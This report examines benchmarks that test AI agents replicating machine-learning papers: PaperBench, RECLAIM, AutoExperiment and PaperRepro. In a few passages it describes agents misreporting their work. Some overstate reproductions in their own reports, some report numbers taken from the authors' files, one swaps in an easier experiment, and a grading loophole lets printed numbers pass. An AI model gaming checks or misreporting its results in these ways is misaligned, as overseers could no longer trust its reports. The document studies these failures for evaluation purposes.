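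## PaperBench: rebuilding results from the paper alone

A replicator with no code to start from must work out every step of a study from its text. PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether AI agents can do this with machine-learning papers (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). In each of its 20 tasks, the agent has to write its own code for one paper's experiments, run it and obtain the published results.

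### What the agent gets and what it hands in

The agent gets the paper, a set of instructions, and an addendum of clarifications from the paper's authors. It can search the web and download standard software and datasets, but it may not look at the authors' code or at anyone else's replication. Each paper comes with a list of forbidden websites. The developers searched the records of 646 runs for those addresses and disqualified ten runs that had used them. They also found that even the authors' code was often incomplete or contained bugs, and they did not expect it to earn full marks.

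The agent submits a folder of code with a script that runs all of it. The developers copy the folder to a fresh machine with one graphics processor and run the script. Only output from this run counts towards results, so an agent gets no credit for a table of numbers it typed in beforehand. In the first experiments the agents' scripts finished in an average of 5.5 minutes, so most of them cannot have repeated much of a paper's experimental work.

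All 20 papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), whose organisers selected them for special presentation. The developers excluded purely theoretical papers and papers that needed several machines, a closed commercial model or new data from human participants. They also excluded papers whose text gave too little detail to replicate. They then contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would help. Both steps probably favoured well-documented papers, since Raff succeeded far more often when authors were willing to answer questions. A score on these 20 papers may therefore overstate how complete machine-learning papers usually are.

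### Partial credit and weighted trees

A replication of a whole paper rarely succeeds or fails outright, so the developers wrote a rubric for each paper that awards partial credit. The rubric is a tree. At the top is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. Below it are branches for the separate contributions, which divide again until each item is small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The agent never sees the rubric. Across the 20 papers there are 8,316 of these final items, each of which the agent passes or fails. They are of three types:

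- *Code development* (3,674 items): the submission appears to contain a correct implementation of some part of the method.
- *Execution* (4,076 items): a particular experiment ran when the developers ran the script.
- *Result match* (566 items): the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

Every item and branch has a weight that reflects its importance. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, and the score at the top of the tree is the agent's score for that paper. The benchmark score is the unweighted average over papers, so a paper on solving physics equations with 1,963 items counts as much as one with 69.

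Suppose a paper proposes a new way to train image classifiers. The following rubric for it has invented weights, and the last column shows how one submission did.

| Branch (weight) | Item | Type | Weight in branch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method (2) | Code for the training procedure | Code | 1 | Pass |
| Main comparison (2) | Code that compares the method with two older ones | Code | 2 | Pass |
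| | The comparison runs and records accuracies | Execution | 1 | Pass |
| | The new method wins by about the published margin | Result | 1 | Fail |
| Test with one component removed (1) | Code for the test | Code | 2 | Pass |
| | The test runs | Execution | 1 | Fail |
| | Accuracy falls by about the published amount | Result | 1 | Fail |

The first branch scores 100%, the second 3/4 = 75% and the third 2/4 = 50%. The overall score is (2 × 100 + 2 × 75 + 1 × 50) / 5 = 80%, although the submission matched none of the paper's results. If the script had crashed at the start, the score would still have been 70%.

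Code items seem to carry a little over half of the weight in the real rubrics, so an agent that wrote flawless code and never ran it could score over 50%. OpenAI's o1 model, in one scaffold, earned 43.3% of the marks for code, 4.5% for execution and none for results, for an overall score of 24.4%.

PaperBench gives credit for code and execution so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. This makes sense for measuring agents but causes a problem for measuring codification, because the best sign that a paper's text was sufficient is a matching result, which contributes only part of the score.

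### An automatic judge

Human experts took tens of hours to grade one submission, so the developers had a language model do it. This judge marks each requirement as passed or failed, based on the paper, the addendum and the most relevant files from the submission. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, grading cost about $66 per submission.

The developers tested the judge's accuracy by grading partial replications of five papers by hand and comparing their grades with the judge's. The judge was right on 83% of items. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that were correct with the share of genuine passes it found, was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. It scored highest on result items (0.94), followed by execution (0.82) and code (0.72).

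One would expect this order, because comparing an output with a published number is fairly simple, whereas judging whether unfamiliar code is correct is hard without running it. The developers acknowledged that, in practice, nobody could fully verify code without running it.

The judge grades result items from the outputs and the log of the run, without the source code. A program that merely printed the published numbers might therefore pass those items, though it should fail the ones for code. The developers said they could not rule out such loopholes.

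### What the authors had to add

The addenda are evidence about the papers themselves, independent of anything the agents did. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors then checked it and resolved ambiguities about the methods or results, often over several rounds. The author's clarifications went into the addendum. For some papers, the developers also wrote a second addendum for the judge alone, with reference information for grading.

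Whenever a clarification supplied a missing detail, the engineers had been unable to settle that detail from the text, even though the paper had already passed a check for sufficient detail. Most of these details were presumably relational tacit knowledge.

The addenda fill gaps in the papers, but they also state which parts the agent can ignore. Those limits on the task are not evidence of how complete the text is. The instructions to agents describe the addendum as providing additional context "if any", so some papers may have needed very little. Starace and colleagues did not report how many clarifications the authors supplied or sort them by kind.

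Anyone could still do this, because the files are public. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, a version of the benchmark in a public collection of AI evaluations, downloads the addenda with the papers. A reader could label each clarification as a missing setting, an ambiguous description, an unstated data-preparation step or a limit on the task. Doing this for 20 papers would take a modest amount of work and would show what kinds of detail good machine-learning papers leave out.

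The count would probably be too low, because the engineers were writing a marking scheme and some gaps appear only when somebody builds the method and it does not work.

Every agent had the addendum, so success shows at most that the paper and the addendum together were sufficient. Agents with the paper alone would presumably do somewhat worse, but the developers did not test this, so their results don't show how much worse. Running the same agent with and without the addendum would measure the gain directly. Unlike Raff's comparison, this one would not depend on which authors chose to reply.

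Because one of the paper's authors helped write each rubric, it may require a detail that is in neither the paper nor the addendum. An agent that made a different but reasonable choice would then fail that item, and its score would not distinguish this failure from a misreading of the text.

### Agents and experts in 2025

In the developers' main experiment, each agent had up to 12 hours per paper and attempted every paper three times. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average score of 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the four other models scored 6% or less.

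Most of the models often stopped early because they treated the task as finished or a problem as unsolvable. The developers therefore tried a second scaffold that removed the option of stopping and prompted the model to take one step at a time. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%. As with CORE-Bench, changing the scaffold could reverse the order of two models on the same papers.

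For comparison, the developers recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning. They chose four papers and arranged three independent attempts at each, assigning participants to the papers they felt most confident about. The participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued.

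On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, including time when a participant's machine was running experiments unattended. This average excludes the fourth paper because the attempt at it ended after 24 hours. On the same three papers, o1 averaged 26.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because it uses their best attempt out of three but the model's average. In a longer run o1 was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

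The table shows how each did on the three types of item. The humans' scores cover three papers and the models' scores cover all 20.

| | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main scaffold | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, main scaffold | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, second scaffold | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, second scaffold, 36 hours | 26.0% | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
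| Best human attempts, 48 hours | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The experts earned less than a tenth of the marks for matching results, even with the authors' clarifications. They wrote most of the code but earned only a fifth of the marks for running it, and they could not match results from experiments they had not run. Their low score therefore doesn't show that the papers were badly documented. Raff did much better, but he had far longer for difficult papers and did not have to repeat most of a paper's experiments on one rented GPU.

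Scores for individual papers may be more useful if they reflect the papers themselves. In that case, different agents should find the same papers hard, and to some extent they did. A paper on statistical inference from simulations got the highest average score in six of the nine combinations of model and scaffold for which the developers published results by paper. In both scaffolds, a paper on fine-tuning reinforcement-learning models got o1's lowest average and Claude's second lowest.

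However, scores also varied a lot between attempts by the same agent. On the easy simulation paper, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts with the second scaffold. The rubrics are not on a common scale either, and the developers pointed out that many different rubrics would be equally valid for the same paper. One paper may score higher than another because its rubric is more generous or its experiments are cheaper to run.

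### The code-only version and the scores of 2026

Running o1 on all 20 papers in the full benchmark cost about $8,000 before grading, so the developers released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge grades only the code items and nobody runs the submission. Grading costs about $10 per paper, and the agent does not need a graphics processor. On this version, o1 scored 43.4%. The invented submission above would score 100%, since it passed every code item.

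Most of the high scores companies have published since then are for the code-only version, though the companies do not always make this obvious. In August 2026, Qwen, which develops a family of open models at the Chinese company Alibaba, listed a "PaperBench" score of 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max. According to a note under the table, this was the code-only version, judged by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the score was an average over three runs of up to 12 hours each.

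The model card of *Kimi K2.5*, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026, gives a PaperBench score of 63.5%. This is almost certainly a code-only score too. Qwen's previous model, Qwen3.7-Max, got a similar 64.8% on the code-only version, and considerably stronger models have since scored far below 63.5% under full scoring. The figure happens to equal Raff's replication rate, but Raff counted whole papers and PaperBench averages partial credit.

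Recent full scores are rare. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study of whether agents can work for as long as a user asks, included three PaperBench papers. The table combines its results with Qwen's and with o1's from 2025.

| Model | Code-only | Full scoring |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | |
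| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 31.8% (three papers) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 35.1% (three papers) |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 40.1% (three papers) |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 59 points lower under full scoring, partly because the conditions differed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents to work for set periods of between five minutes and 3.3 hours, and averaged the scores. They also limited each submission's script to four hours, and six of the 19 scripts they graded reached that limit. The full scores would probably have been higher with the 12 hours that Qwen allowed. The order of the three models means little, because some runs had no grade and GPT-6 Astra's average covers only four of its nine runs.

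There is no reliable way to convert scores between the code-only version and the full one. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two for o1 (r = 0.48). The line they fitted to o1's scores would convert 93% on the code-only version to about 47% on the full one, but this is only a rough illustration because o1 never scored anywhere near 93%.

Even two code-only scores may not be comparable if they came from different judges. Inspect Evals advises using the same judge for all models being compared. Qwen used a different judge from the o3-mini that graded o1, and does not report how often its judge agrees with human graders. Differences of two or three points near the top of the scale, such as those between Qwen3.8-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could easily come from the judge's mistakes.

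The rise from 43% to 93% is too large to explain that way, and agents have become much better at writing code from a paper. Some of the improvement may come from practice. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that Chinese research institutes trained partly on reproducing research, using a list of 2,960 papers as source material. For some tasks they withheld the original implementation so the model had to write its own. Contamination, discussed in a later section, may also have helped. Better documentation cannot explain the rise, because the papers and their addenda are the same as in 2025.

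### Code that nobody runs

In the code-only version, the agent and the judge rely on the same documents, so the 93% result can't show that these papers, with their addenda, contain nearly everything a replicator needs. If a paper omits a detail that turns out to matter, the agent may make a plausible choice and the judge, who has read the same text, may accept it. The judge will catch the omission only if the author included that detail in the rubric.

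Likewise, an inspector who had only the circuit diagram would have approved a TEA laser whose capacitor sat on the bench. The builder learned that something was missing only by switching the laser on.

Running a replication's code and comparing its output with the paper can reveal gaps in the text, though a mismatch can have other causes. PaperBench's result items, which grade this comparison, therefore bear most directly on codification. The agents of 2025 earned at most 1.4% of the marks for these items, but they had run so few of the experiments that their failures are hardly evidence about the papers.

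## RECLAIM and AutoExperiment: what happens when code is missing

CORE-Bench gives every agent the authors' code and PaperBench withholds it from every agent, so neither shows how much difference the code makes. *RECLAIM*, a benchmark that researchers at the University of Illinois published in September 2026, covers both situations with 100 machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2025. The agent gets whatever the authors released with each paper, and a third of the papers have no released code.

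### Papers grouped by what their authors released

The developers sorted the papers into three groups:

- *Run* (34 papers): the authors released code, data and trained weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training. The agent only has to run the experiment.
- *Retrain* (33 papers): the authors released code but no weights, so the agent has to train the model first.
- *Reimplement* (33 papers): the authors released no code. The agent has to write the method from the paper's text, though the data are public.

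The developers deliberately made the groups almost equal in size. But in a random sample from the conference, 33% of the papers they could classify belonged to Run, 44% to Retrain and 13% to Reimplement. The rest were not empirical or depended on something outsiders could not get.

Unlike CORE-Bench, *RECLAIM* does not require that anyone has already run the code successfully. Its developers checked only that the files were accessible, and some of the code turned out to be faulty. In one case, a capitalization mismatch prevented the program from applying the paper's new method. In another, the training script did not pass on a setting that should have been 0.9, so the program used 0.5 without warning. Agents found and fixed both errors, then matched the published results.

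### One result per paper

For each paper, the developers chose one target result in advance, taken from the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim. One target, for example, is 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images. For 62 papers, the agent has to match a number to within 5%, unless the authors state their own tolerance. For most of the others, it has to beat a baseline or reach a threshold. The agent has the target number but must work out from the paper which experimental settings produce it.

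A tolerance of 5% can be too generous. The paper with the mismatched letters proposes a change to how language models are built, and its target is a perplexity of 25.76. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The agent's repaired version scored 24.93, which counted as a match. But the ordinary model the agent trained for comparison scored 25.07, also within 5% of the target. In cases like this, you can't tell from the score alone whether the agent used the new method.

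The benchmark therefore relies on an audit by a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, which reads the logs and saved files from each run and traces every reported number to the command that produced it. It also checks that the agent ran the right experiment. It can recalculate a result from saved outputs, but it does not repeat the run. It scores each run from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction, and an agent that copies its answer from the paper gets zero.

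Three people also graded the runs, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's F1 score for identifying reproductions was 0.82 against their grades, about the same as PaperBench's judge.

The agents' own reports were much less reliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, listing 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

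### Success with and without code

The developers ran four agents once on each paper, all in the same simple scaffold. The table shows how many papers each agent reproduced.

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
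| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| All four | 31 of 136 (23%) | 29 of 132 (22%) | 13 of 132 (10%) |

The best rates in the three groups were 41%, 27% and 15%, but they did not all come from the same agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest overall, fell from 41% with everything released to 12% without code. This difference is statistically significant (z = 2.7), although its rough 95% interval is wide, from 9 to 49 percentage points. DeepSeek's smaller fall between Run and Retrain could easily be chance (z = 1.2).

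No other agent's fall from Run to Reimplement is distinguishable from chance on its own. The same test gives z of about 1.2 for Qwen, 1.1 for Muse Spark and 0.4 for MiniMax. But every agent did worst without code, which is probably not a coincidence. Muse Spark beat DeepSeek in the Reimplement group by one paper, which is too small a difference to rank them.

Missing weights seem to have mattered much less than missing code. The agents' combined success rate was almost the same in the Run and Retrain groups, and less than half as high in the Reimplement group. This makes sense if the agents mostly lacked information rather than computing time. Weights save the agent from training a model but reveal little about how the authors trained it. The code records this in detail.

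### How the runs failed

Another language model read the record of each run and assigned the run one main outcome. The table compares papers with code (the Run and Retrain groups together) to papers without code.

| Main outcome | With code (268 runs) | Without code (132 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 59 (22%) | 13 (10%) |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 61 (23%) | 15 (11%) |
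| Rebuilt some or all of the method without checking it against the paper | 25 (9%) | 38 (29%) |
| Ran a different experiment | 22 (8%) | 24 (18%) |
| Used the wrong model, data or scale | 27 (10%) | 11 (8%) |
| Never started the experiment | 3 (1%) | 10 (8%) |
| Reported a number found in the authors' files | 9 (3%) | 0 |
| Software failures, runs that ended too early, and unlabelled runs | 62 (23%) | 21 (16%) |

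The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A paper that proposes a new method usually also reports how an older method performed. An agent can reimplement the older method first and check whether it reproduces the published score. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the shared code or settings, and there is little point in adding the new method yet.

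MiniMax-M2.7 tried to replicate a paper about classifying images when some categories have very few examples. Its version of the standard method reached 54.2% accuracy, while the paper reported 61.4%. The agent noted the gap but kept building on its own version. Its best result for the new method was 40.8%, far below the target of 65.9%.

The paper might have omitted a detail that explains the missing seven points, or the agent's code might have had a mistake. The agent never investigated, so we can't tell which from its failure. The paper did contain a number that could have warned the agent early on, and a careful newcomer would have used it. The agents that succeeded without code generally made this kind of check before using much computing time.

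Stronger agents made this mistake less often. The two weakest agents, Qwen and MiniMax, made it in 43 runs and the two strongest in 20, so much of it reflects the agents' skill. Stronger agents did not do better at avoiding the wrong model, data or scale, with 17 cases among the two weakest and 21 among the two strongest. For seven papers, a configuration file or the description released with the model gave a different setting from the paper. Greater skill may not help an agent decide which document is right, but the authors could easily say which setting they used.

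Agents without code also often ran a different experiment from the one assigned. On a paper about which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour, DeepSeek was supposed to implement one of several methods, but it chose another because it was easier to write, and reported that result. It made this choice before writing any code, so it had not run into a gap in the paper's text.

### Unspent budgets

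Each paper came with a budget of 8, 32 or 96 hours on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The developers had to estimate how much computing time each experiment would take, because only 20 of the 100 papers gave enough information to determine it directly from the text. This is itself a gap in the documentation that would matter to anyone planning to resume the work.

The agents rarely used their whole budget, and failed runs used 29% of it on average. On the 12 papers with the largest budgets, the agents used only 6% of their time and succeeded once in 48 attempts. A larger budget would therefore have made little difference, because the agents mostly stopped for other reasons.

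Many of the failures thus occurred because the agent gave up, and Raff would also have failed far more often if he had given up early. A scaffold that made these agents continue might raise their success rates, although PaperBench tried this and it helped one model and hurt another.

### What DeepSeek's fall says about the papers

On its own, DeepSeek's 12% success rate without code is weak evidence of how complete those papers are. The same agent failed on 59% of the papers for which it had code, data and weights, so it would probably have failed on many of the others even if their text had been complete. Comparing the two groups partly corrects for this, because the agent, scaffold and auditor are the same and the agent's general weakness lowers both rates. The drop from 41% to 12% is therefore a rough estimate of how much the code helped this agent beyond what the text provided.

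Gundersen and colleagues, replicating papers by hand, also had much more success when the authors had shared code. But both comparisons are between different papers, and those whose authors chose not to release code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. In *RECLAIM* they needed more computing. The target experiments in the Reimplement group took an estimated 19 H100-hours on average, compared with 4 in the Run group. Eight of the 12 papers with the largest budgets were in the Reimplement group and none were in the Run group.

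The papers with the largest budgets do not explain most of the fall in DeepSeek's success rate. The four agents together succeeded only once on those papers, so at least three of DeepSeek's four successes on papers without code came from the other 25. Its success rate on those 25 was therefore 12% or 16%, still far below 41%.

Raff never looked at the authors' code, but his success rate was still nine points lower on papers without it, which gives a rough idea of how much harder those papers might be in themselves. If the same difference applied here, the missing code itself would account for about two-thirds of DeepSeek's 29-point fall. This is only a guess, because Raff's papers were much older and DeepSeek's true fall could be as small as nine points.

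Contamination could also make the code look more useful than it was. All four models are newer than the papers and may have seen the released code during training. An agent that remembers a repair to that code has an advantage it could not have on a paper whose code was never public.

No human tried to reproduce the 100 papers on the same computers, so there is no independent check on which targets were achievable. This matters most for the 76 runs in which the agent carried out the right experiment but missed the target. The agent might have made a subtle mistake, the different hardware or random starting values might have changed the result, or the published number might have been wrong. If all 76 runs had counted as successes, the combined success rates would have been 40% for Run, 50% for Retrain and 21% for Reimplement. The uncertainty therefore greatly affects the overall success rate,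 but papers without code would still have the lowest rate.

Other AI agents may achieve higher rates than these, because the developers did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini, which would have cost too much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is extremely cheap. At list prices, its input and output text for the whole benchmark cost about $15, and almost all the rest of the spending on it was for graphics processors. Better agents would probably fail less often for reasons unrelated to the papers, which would make the comparison between groups more informative. It is hard to say whether they would also narrow the gap, because they might fill in more of what the text omits but might also make much better use of the code.

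### Removing code from the same paper

A more direct way to find out what code adds is to vary how much of it the agent gets while keeping the paper the same. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Reproduction to Replication* with a benchmark called AutoExperiment. They took working code for four machine-learning papers and removed up to five functions from it. A function is a named block of code that does one job, such as preparing the data or calculating the error that a model should reduce.

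The agent gets the paper, the remaining code and the command that runs the experiment. It has to write the missing functions from the paper's description, run the experiment and reproduce the original result. The task is close to a rerun when few functions are missing and becomes more like a reimplementation as that number grows.

The agents used models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their success rate fell rapidly as more functions were missing. Agents that could run their code and fix errors as they went did better than systems that followed a fixed series of steps. Kim and colleagues found that agents were considerably more likely to solve a task at least once in five attempts than in a single attempt.

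AutoExperiment removes code while keeping the paper, data and experiment the same. The resulting fall in agents' performance therefore cannot come from differences between papers with and without shared code, which is the main objection to *RECLAIM*'s comparison. There is also little doubt that the target is achievable, since the complete code produces it. If an agent succeeds with the original function but fails when it has to write that function itself, either the paper's explanation of the function was inadequate or the agent could not follow it.

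*AutoExperiment* could show where a paper's gaps are. If several good agents can rewrite the function that defines the model but not the one that prepares the data, the paper's description of the data preparation is probably a weak point. *RECLAIM* can't locate gaps this way because all the code is missing in its Reimplement group.

However, success would fall quickly as more functions are removed even if the paper described all of them equally well. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each function right, and these chances are independent, it would succeed only 33% of the time with five functions missing (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The fall would indicate gaps in the text only if it were steeper than the agent's success rate on single functions would predict, or if the agent failed much more often on certain functions than on others of similar complexity.

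The improvement over five attempts is also ambiguous. The text may be sufficient, and the agent may make a careless mistake on one attempt and avoid it on the next. But an agent could also succeed by guessing something the paper leaves out. If the paper failed to specify a choice with four equally plausible options, an agent picking at random would have a 25% chance of being right on one attempt and a 76% chance of being right at least once in five. Comparing the successful and failed attempts would help, because an agent that is guessing should make different choices on the points the paper leaves open.

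Four papers are far too few to represent machine learning, let alone to compare it with another field. Removing different combinations of functions can turn four papers into many tasks, but those tasks still depend on how well the same four papers are written. All four papers also had working code, so the benchmark provides no evidence about authors who never released any.

The remaining code also gives the agent hints, because it shows each missing function's name, inputs and required output. An agent could use these to write a function that the paper barely describes, so success with five functions missing is weaker evidence about the text than success with no code at all. An agent might also remember a missing function from its training, because the complete code is public.

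A study could combine the two designs by giving an agent RECLAIM's 34 Run papers twice, once with the original code and once, in a fresh session, with only the text and public data. Because both runs would use the same papers, the difference in results would measure what the code adds, and it would do so on many more papers than AutoExperiment has. RECLAIM's developers have published the software and the list of papers, so another group could do this fairly easily. They also designed the benchmark so that others can rebuild it each year from new conference papers. Using papers newer than the agent's training data would greatly reduce the risk that the agent remembers the code.

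## PaperRepro: sorting tacit knowledge into kinds and measuring each

Code is not the only thing that can fill a gap in a paper. A replicator might find the missing detail in an earlier paper on the same problem, discover it when a program fails, or know it from having built many similar systems. PaperRepro, an AI agent for replicating machine-learning papers, uses all three. Its developers, who described it in March 2026, treat each source as recovering a different kind of tacit knowledge, and they borrow Collins's names for the kinds: relational, somatic and collective. (An unrelated system with the same name, described in *PaperRepro* (2026), reruns authors' code for social science papers.)

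### Four levels of resources

An agent replicating a paper has to make many implementation decisions, such as how to scale the data or when to stop training. PaperRepro defines a paper's tacit knowledge as the decisions that an agent cannot settle from the paper but can with more resources. It distinguishes four levels of resources, each including the ones before it.

In the table, D(R) is the set of decisions a particular agent can settle with resources R, and a minus sign means leaving out the decisions it could already settle with the resources after the sign.

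| Level | What the agent has | What it can newly settle |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The paper | D(R0), the codified part |
| R1 | Also related papers and their code | Relational knowledge = D(R1) − D(R0) |
| R2 | Also feedback from running its own code | Somatic knowledge = D(R2) − D(R1) |
| R3 | Also a community's implementations, with feedback from running them | Collective knowledge = D(R3) − D(R2) |

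All the tacit knowledge together is D(R3) − D(R0).

Suppose a paper on forecasting electricity demand states only that the researchers "normalised the data". This usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. But the researchers might have calculated those two numbers once, from the whole training period, or separately for each stretch of data given to the model. The text doesn't specify which, so the agent cannot settle it at R0.

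At R1, the agent looks at the code of the papers this one builds on. If they all use the training period, it can reasonably do the same, and the missing detail was relational. If they disagree, the agent can try both versions at R2. One might give roughly the published error and the other twice as much, which would make the detail somatic. The runs also might not show which version is right, because a mistake elsewhere in the program distorts both results. At R3, the agent can draw on experience with dozens of forecasting papers and may know that models of this type train properly only with the second version, which would make the detail collective.

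So the same omission, which half a sentence in the paper could have prevented, can belong to any of the three kinds, depending on what others have published and how well the agent's experiments go.

### Borrowed code, debugging and notes

To find useful related papers, PaperRepro has five language-model reviewers rank the candidates by how much their code would help. It favours papers with a good average rank and little disagreement between reviewers. It then divides the new method into parts and marks whether to reuse each one from a related paper, adapt it, or write it from scratch.

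PGL, a recommendation method, needs a graph that links similar items, and two earlier methods had code for one. The agent could reuse FREEDOM's code for a fixed graph unchanged, but it would have had to adapt LATTICE's code for a graph that changes during training. PaperRepro gave FREEDOM's code a relevance weight of 0.45 plus a standard bonus of 0.15 for reusable code, and LATTICE's a weight of 0.37. It therefore chose the fixed graph, which PGL's official code also uses.

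Next, the agent runs its program, diagnoses what went wrong and makes small edits. It repeats this until its result is close enough to the official implementation's or it runs out of attempts.

For the last level, the developers had the agent replicate 191 mostly older papers, grouped by how similar their implementations were. In each group, a language model looked for recurring practices. It kept those that appeared in at least half of the group's papers and reliably improved replications of a separate set of 30 papers. On one task, the first round produced elementary programming rules, the second training tricks and the third broader advice about design. For a new paper, PaperRepro consults the notes from the three most relevant groups.

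### The test on 40 papers

The developers tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers covering ten tasks in three areas: recommender systems, time series, and learning from graphs (networks of linked items). They ran each paper's method on two datasets and measured how far the agent's result was from that of the official code:

gap = |official result − agent's result| / (the larger of the two) × 100%

If the official code reaches an accuracy of 0.80 and the agent's code reaches 0.72, the gap is 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%. A program that does not run scores zero, so its gap is 100%.

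This measure comes from *AutoReproduce* (Zhao, Sang and colleagues, 2025), whose system was the strongest of the five that PaperRepro competed against. AutoReproduce reads the three most relevant papers that a paper cites, along with any code they have, and tests its own code on small batches of data, so it has roughly the resources of R2. Of the other four systems, ReAct and OpenHands are general-purpose agents, while Paper2Code and DeepCode specialise in turning papers into code. All six systems, including PaperRepro, used Claude Opus 4.5 and had five attempts of up to two hours at each paper.

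| System | Recommendation | Time series | Graphs | Average over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 79.9% | 79.6% | 79.3% | 79.6% |
| OpenHands | 65.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Paper2Code | 56.0% | 59.5% | 57.4% | 57.9% |
| DeepCode | 51.5% | 55.1% | 52.7% | 53.3% |
| AutoReproduce | 33.2% | 36.5% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| PaperRepro | 10.8% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 10.0% |

PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, and it had the smallest gap on every task, from 3.3% for long-term forecasting to 25.4% for detecting anomalies in time series. It also scored higher than AutoReproduce when three experts per task rated the code itself, averaging 8.5 out of 10 against 6.2.

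The size of the gap is harder to interpret. If a new method improves on an old one by 5%, an agent that implements only the old method has a gap of just under 5%. The gap also depends on how researchers express a result. Accuracies of 95% and 90% give a gap of about 5%, but the same results written as error rates, 5% and 10%, give 50%.

A more serious problem is that PaperRepro's debugging loop works towards the same number the developers use to grade it. The agent gets a reference result and keeps editing until its own result is close. It may get there by finding the authors' choice, or by finding a different one that happens to give a similar number. The developers' list of inputs common to all six systems does not include the official code's result, so the loop may also have given PaperRepro an advantage.

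### Removing one component at a time

To measure each component's contribution, the developers removed the components one at a time in two of the three areas. The table shows the resulting gap, with the rise in percentage points in brackets.

| Component removed | Recommendation | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Code from related papers ("relational") | 21.8% (+11.0) | 25.4% (+15.5) |
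| Notes from earlier replications ("collective") | 36.9% (+26.1) | 38.7% (+28.7) |
| The filter that selects related papers | 44.3% (+33.6) | 47.7% (+37.7) |
| Feedback from running the code ("somatic") | 49.6% (+38.8) | 52.3% (+42.4) |

These rises add up to 109 points for recommendation and 124 for time series, although the gap could rise by only about 90 points before reaching its maximum. They overlap because removing one component also makes others less useful. The rises therefore can't be read as shares of what papers leave out, and they don't show that somatic knowledge is the largest part.

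Feedback has the largest effect at least partly because any program that crashes gets a gap of 100%. The gaps in the last row would result if, without feedback, 43% of the recommendation programs and 47% of the time-series programs crashed and the rest did as well as before. Some of those crashes might come from a detail missing from the paper, but others would come from the agent's own slips, such as a misspelled variable name, which a better paper couldn't prevent.

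Related code presents the opposite problem, because an agent may copy details it did not need to look up. In the recommendation and time-series tests, PaperRepro reused or adapted more than 70% of its code from related papers, yet removing the related-code component lowered its score by only 11 to 16 points. Evidently it could have written much of that code itself or worked it out from the notes.

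Removing the filter hurt performance more than removing the related code altogether. This may be because the filter also determines how the papers are grouped for the notes, or because irrelevant papers mislead the agent. The agent did best with two related papers on two of the harder tasks, and with four on two easier ones. Extra material can lead the agent to abandon a correct decision, whereas the formulas assume that an agent with more resources can settle everything it could settle before.

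Without the notes, PaperRepro's gap was 37% to 39%, slightly worse than AutoReproduce's 33% to 36%, with broadly similar resources. So the notes probably account for most of PaperRepro's lead.

None of these experiments measures the sets in the definition, because those sets contain decisions and the experiments score results. One wrong decision can ruin a result while ten others barely affect it. A direct test would give the agent the paper alone, then add one level at a time, checking at each step which decisions it gets right. The ablation table has no row for the paper alone.

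### Tacit for which agent?

D(R) is always relative to a particular agent, so the same paper contains less tacit knowledge for a stronger agent. If an agent could guess every missing detail correctly, the paper would contain no tacit knowledge for that agent, even if it was carelessly written.

The developers tried to show that the knowledge in their notes does not depend on the model. They built one set of notes with Claude Opus 4.5 and another with a smaller model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and gave them to four other models. Both sets helped all four, with average gains between 9.4% and 13.2%. So several models of that period lacked some of the same knowledge, though a much better model might already have it.

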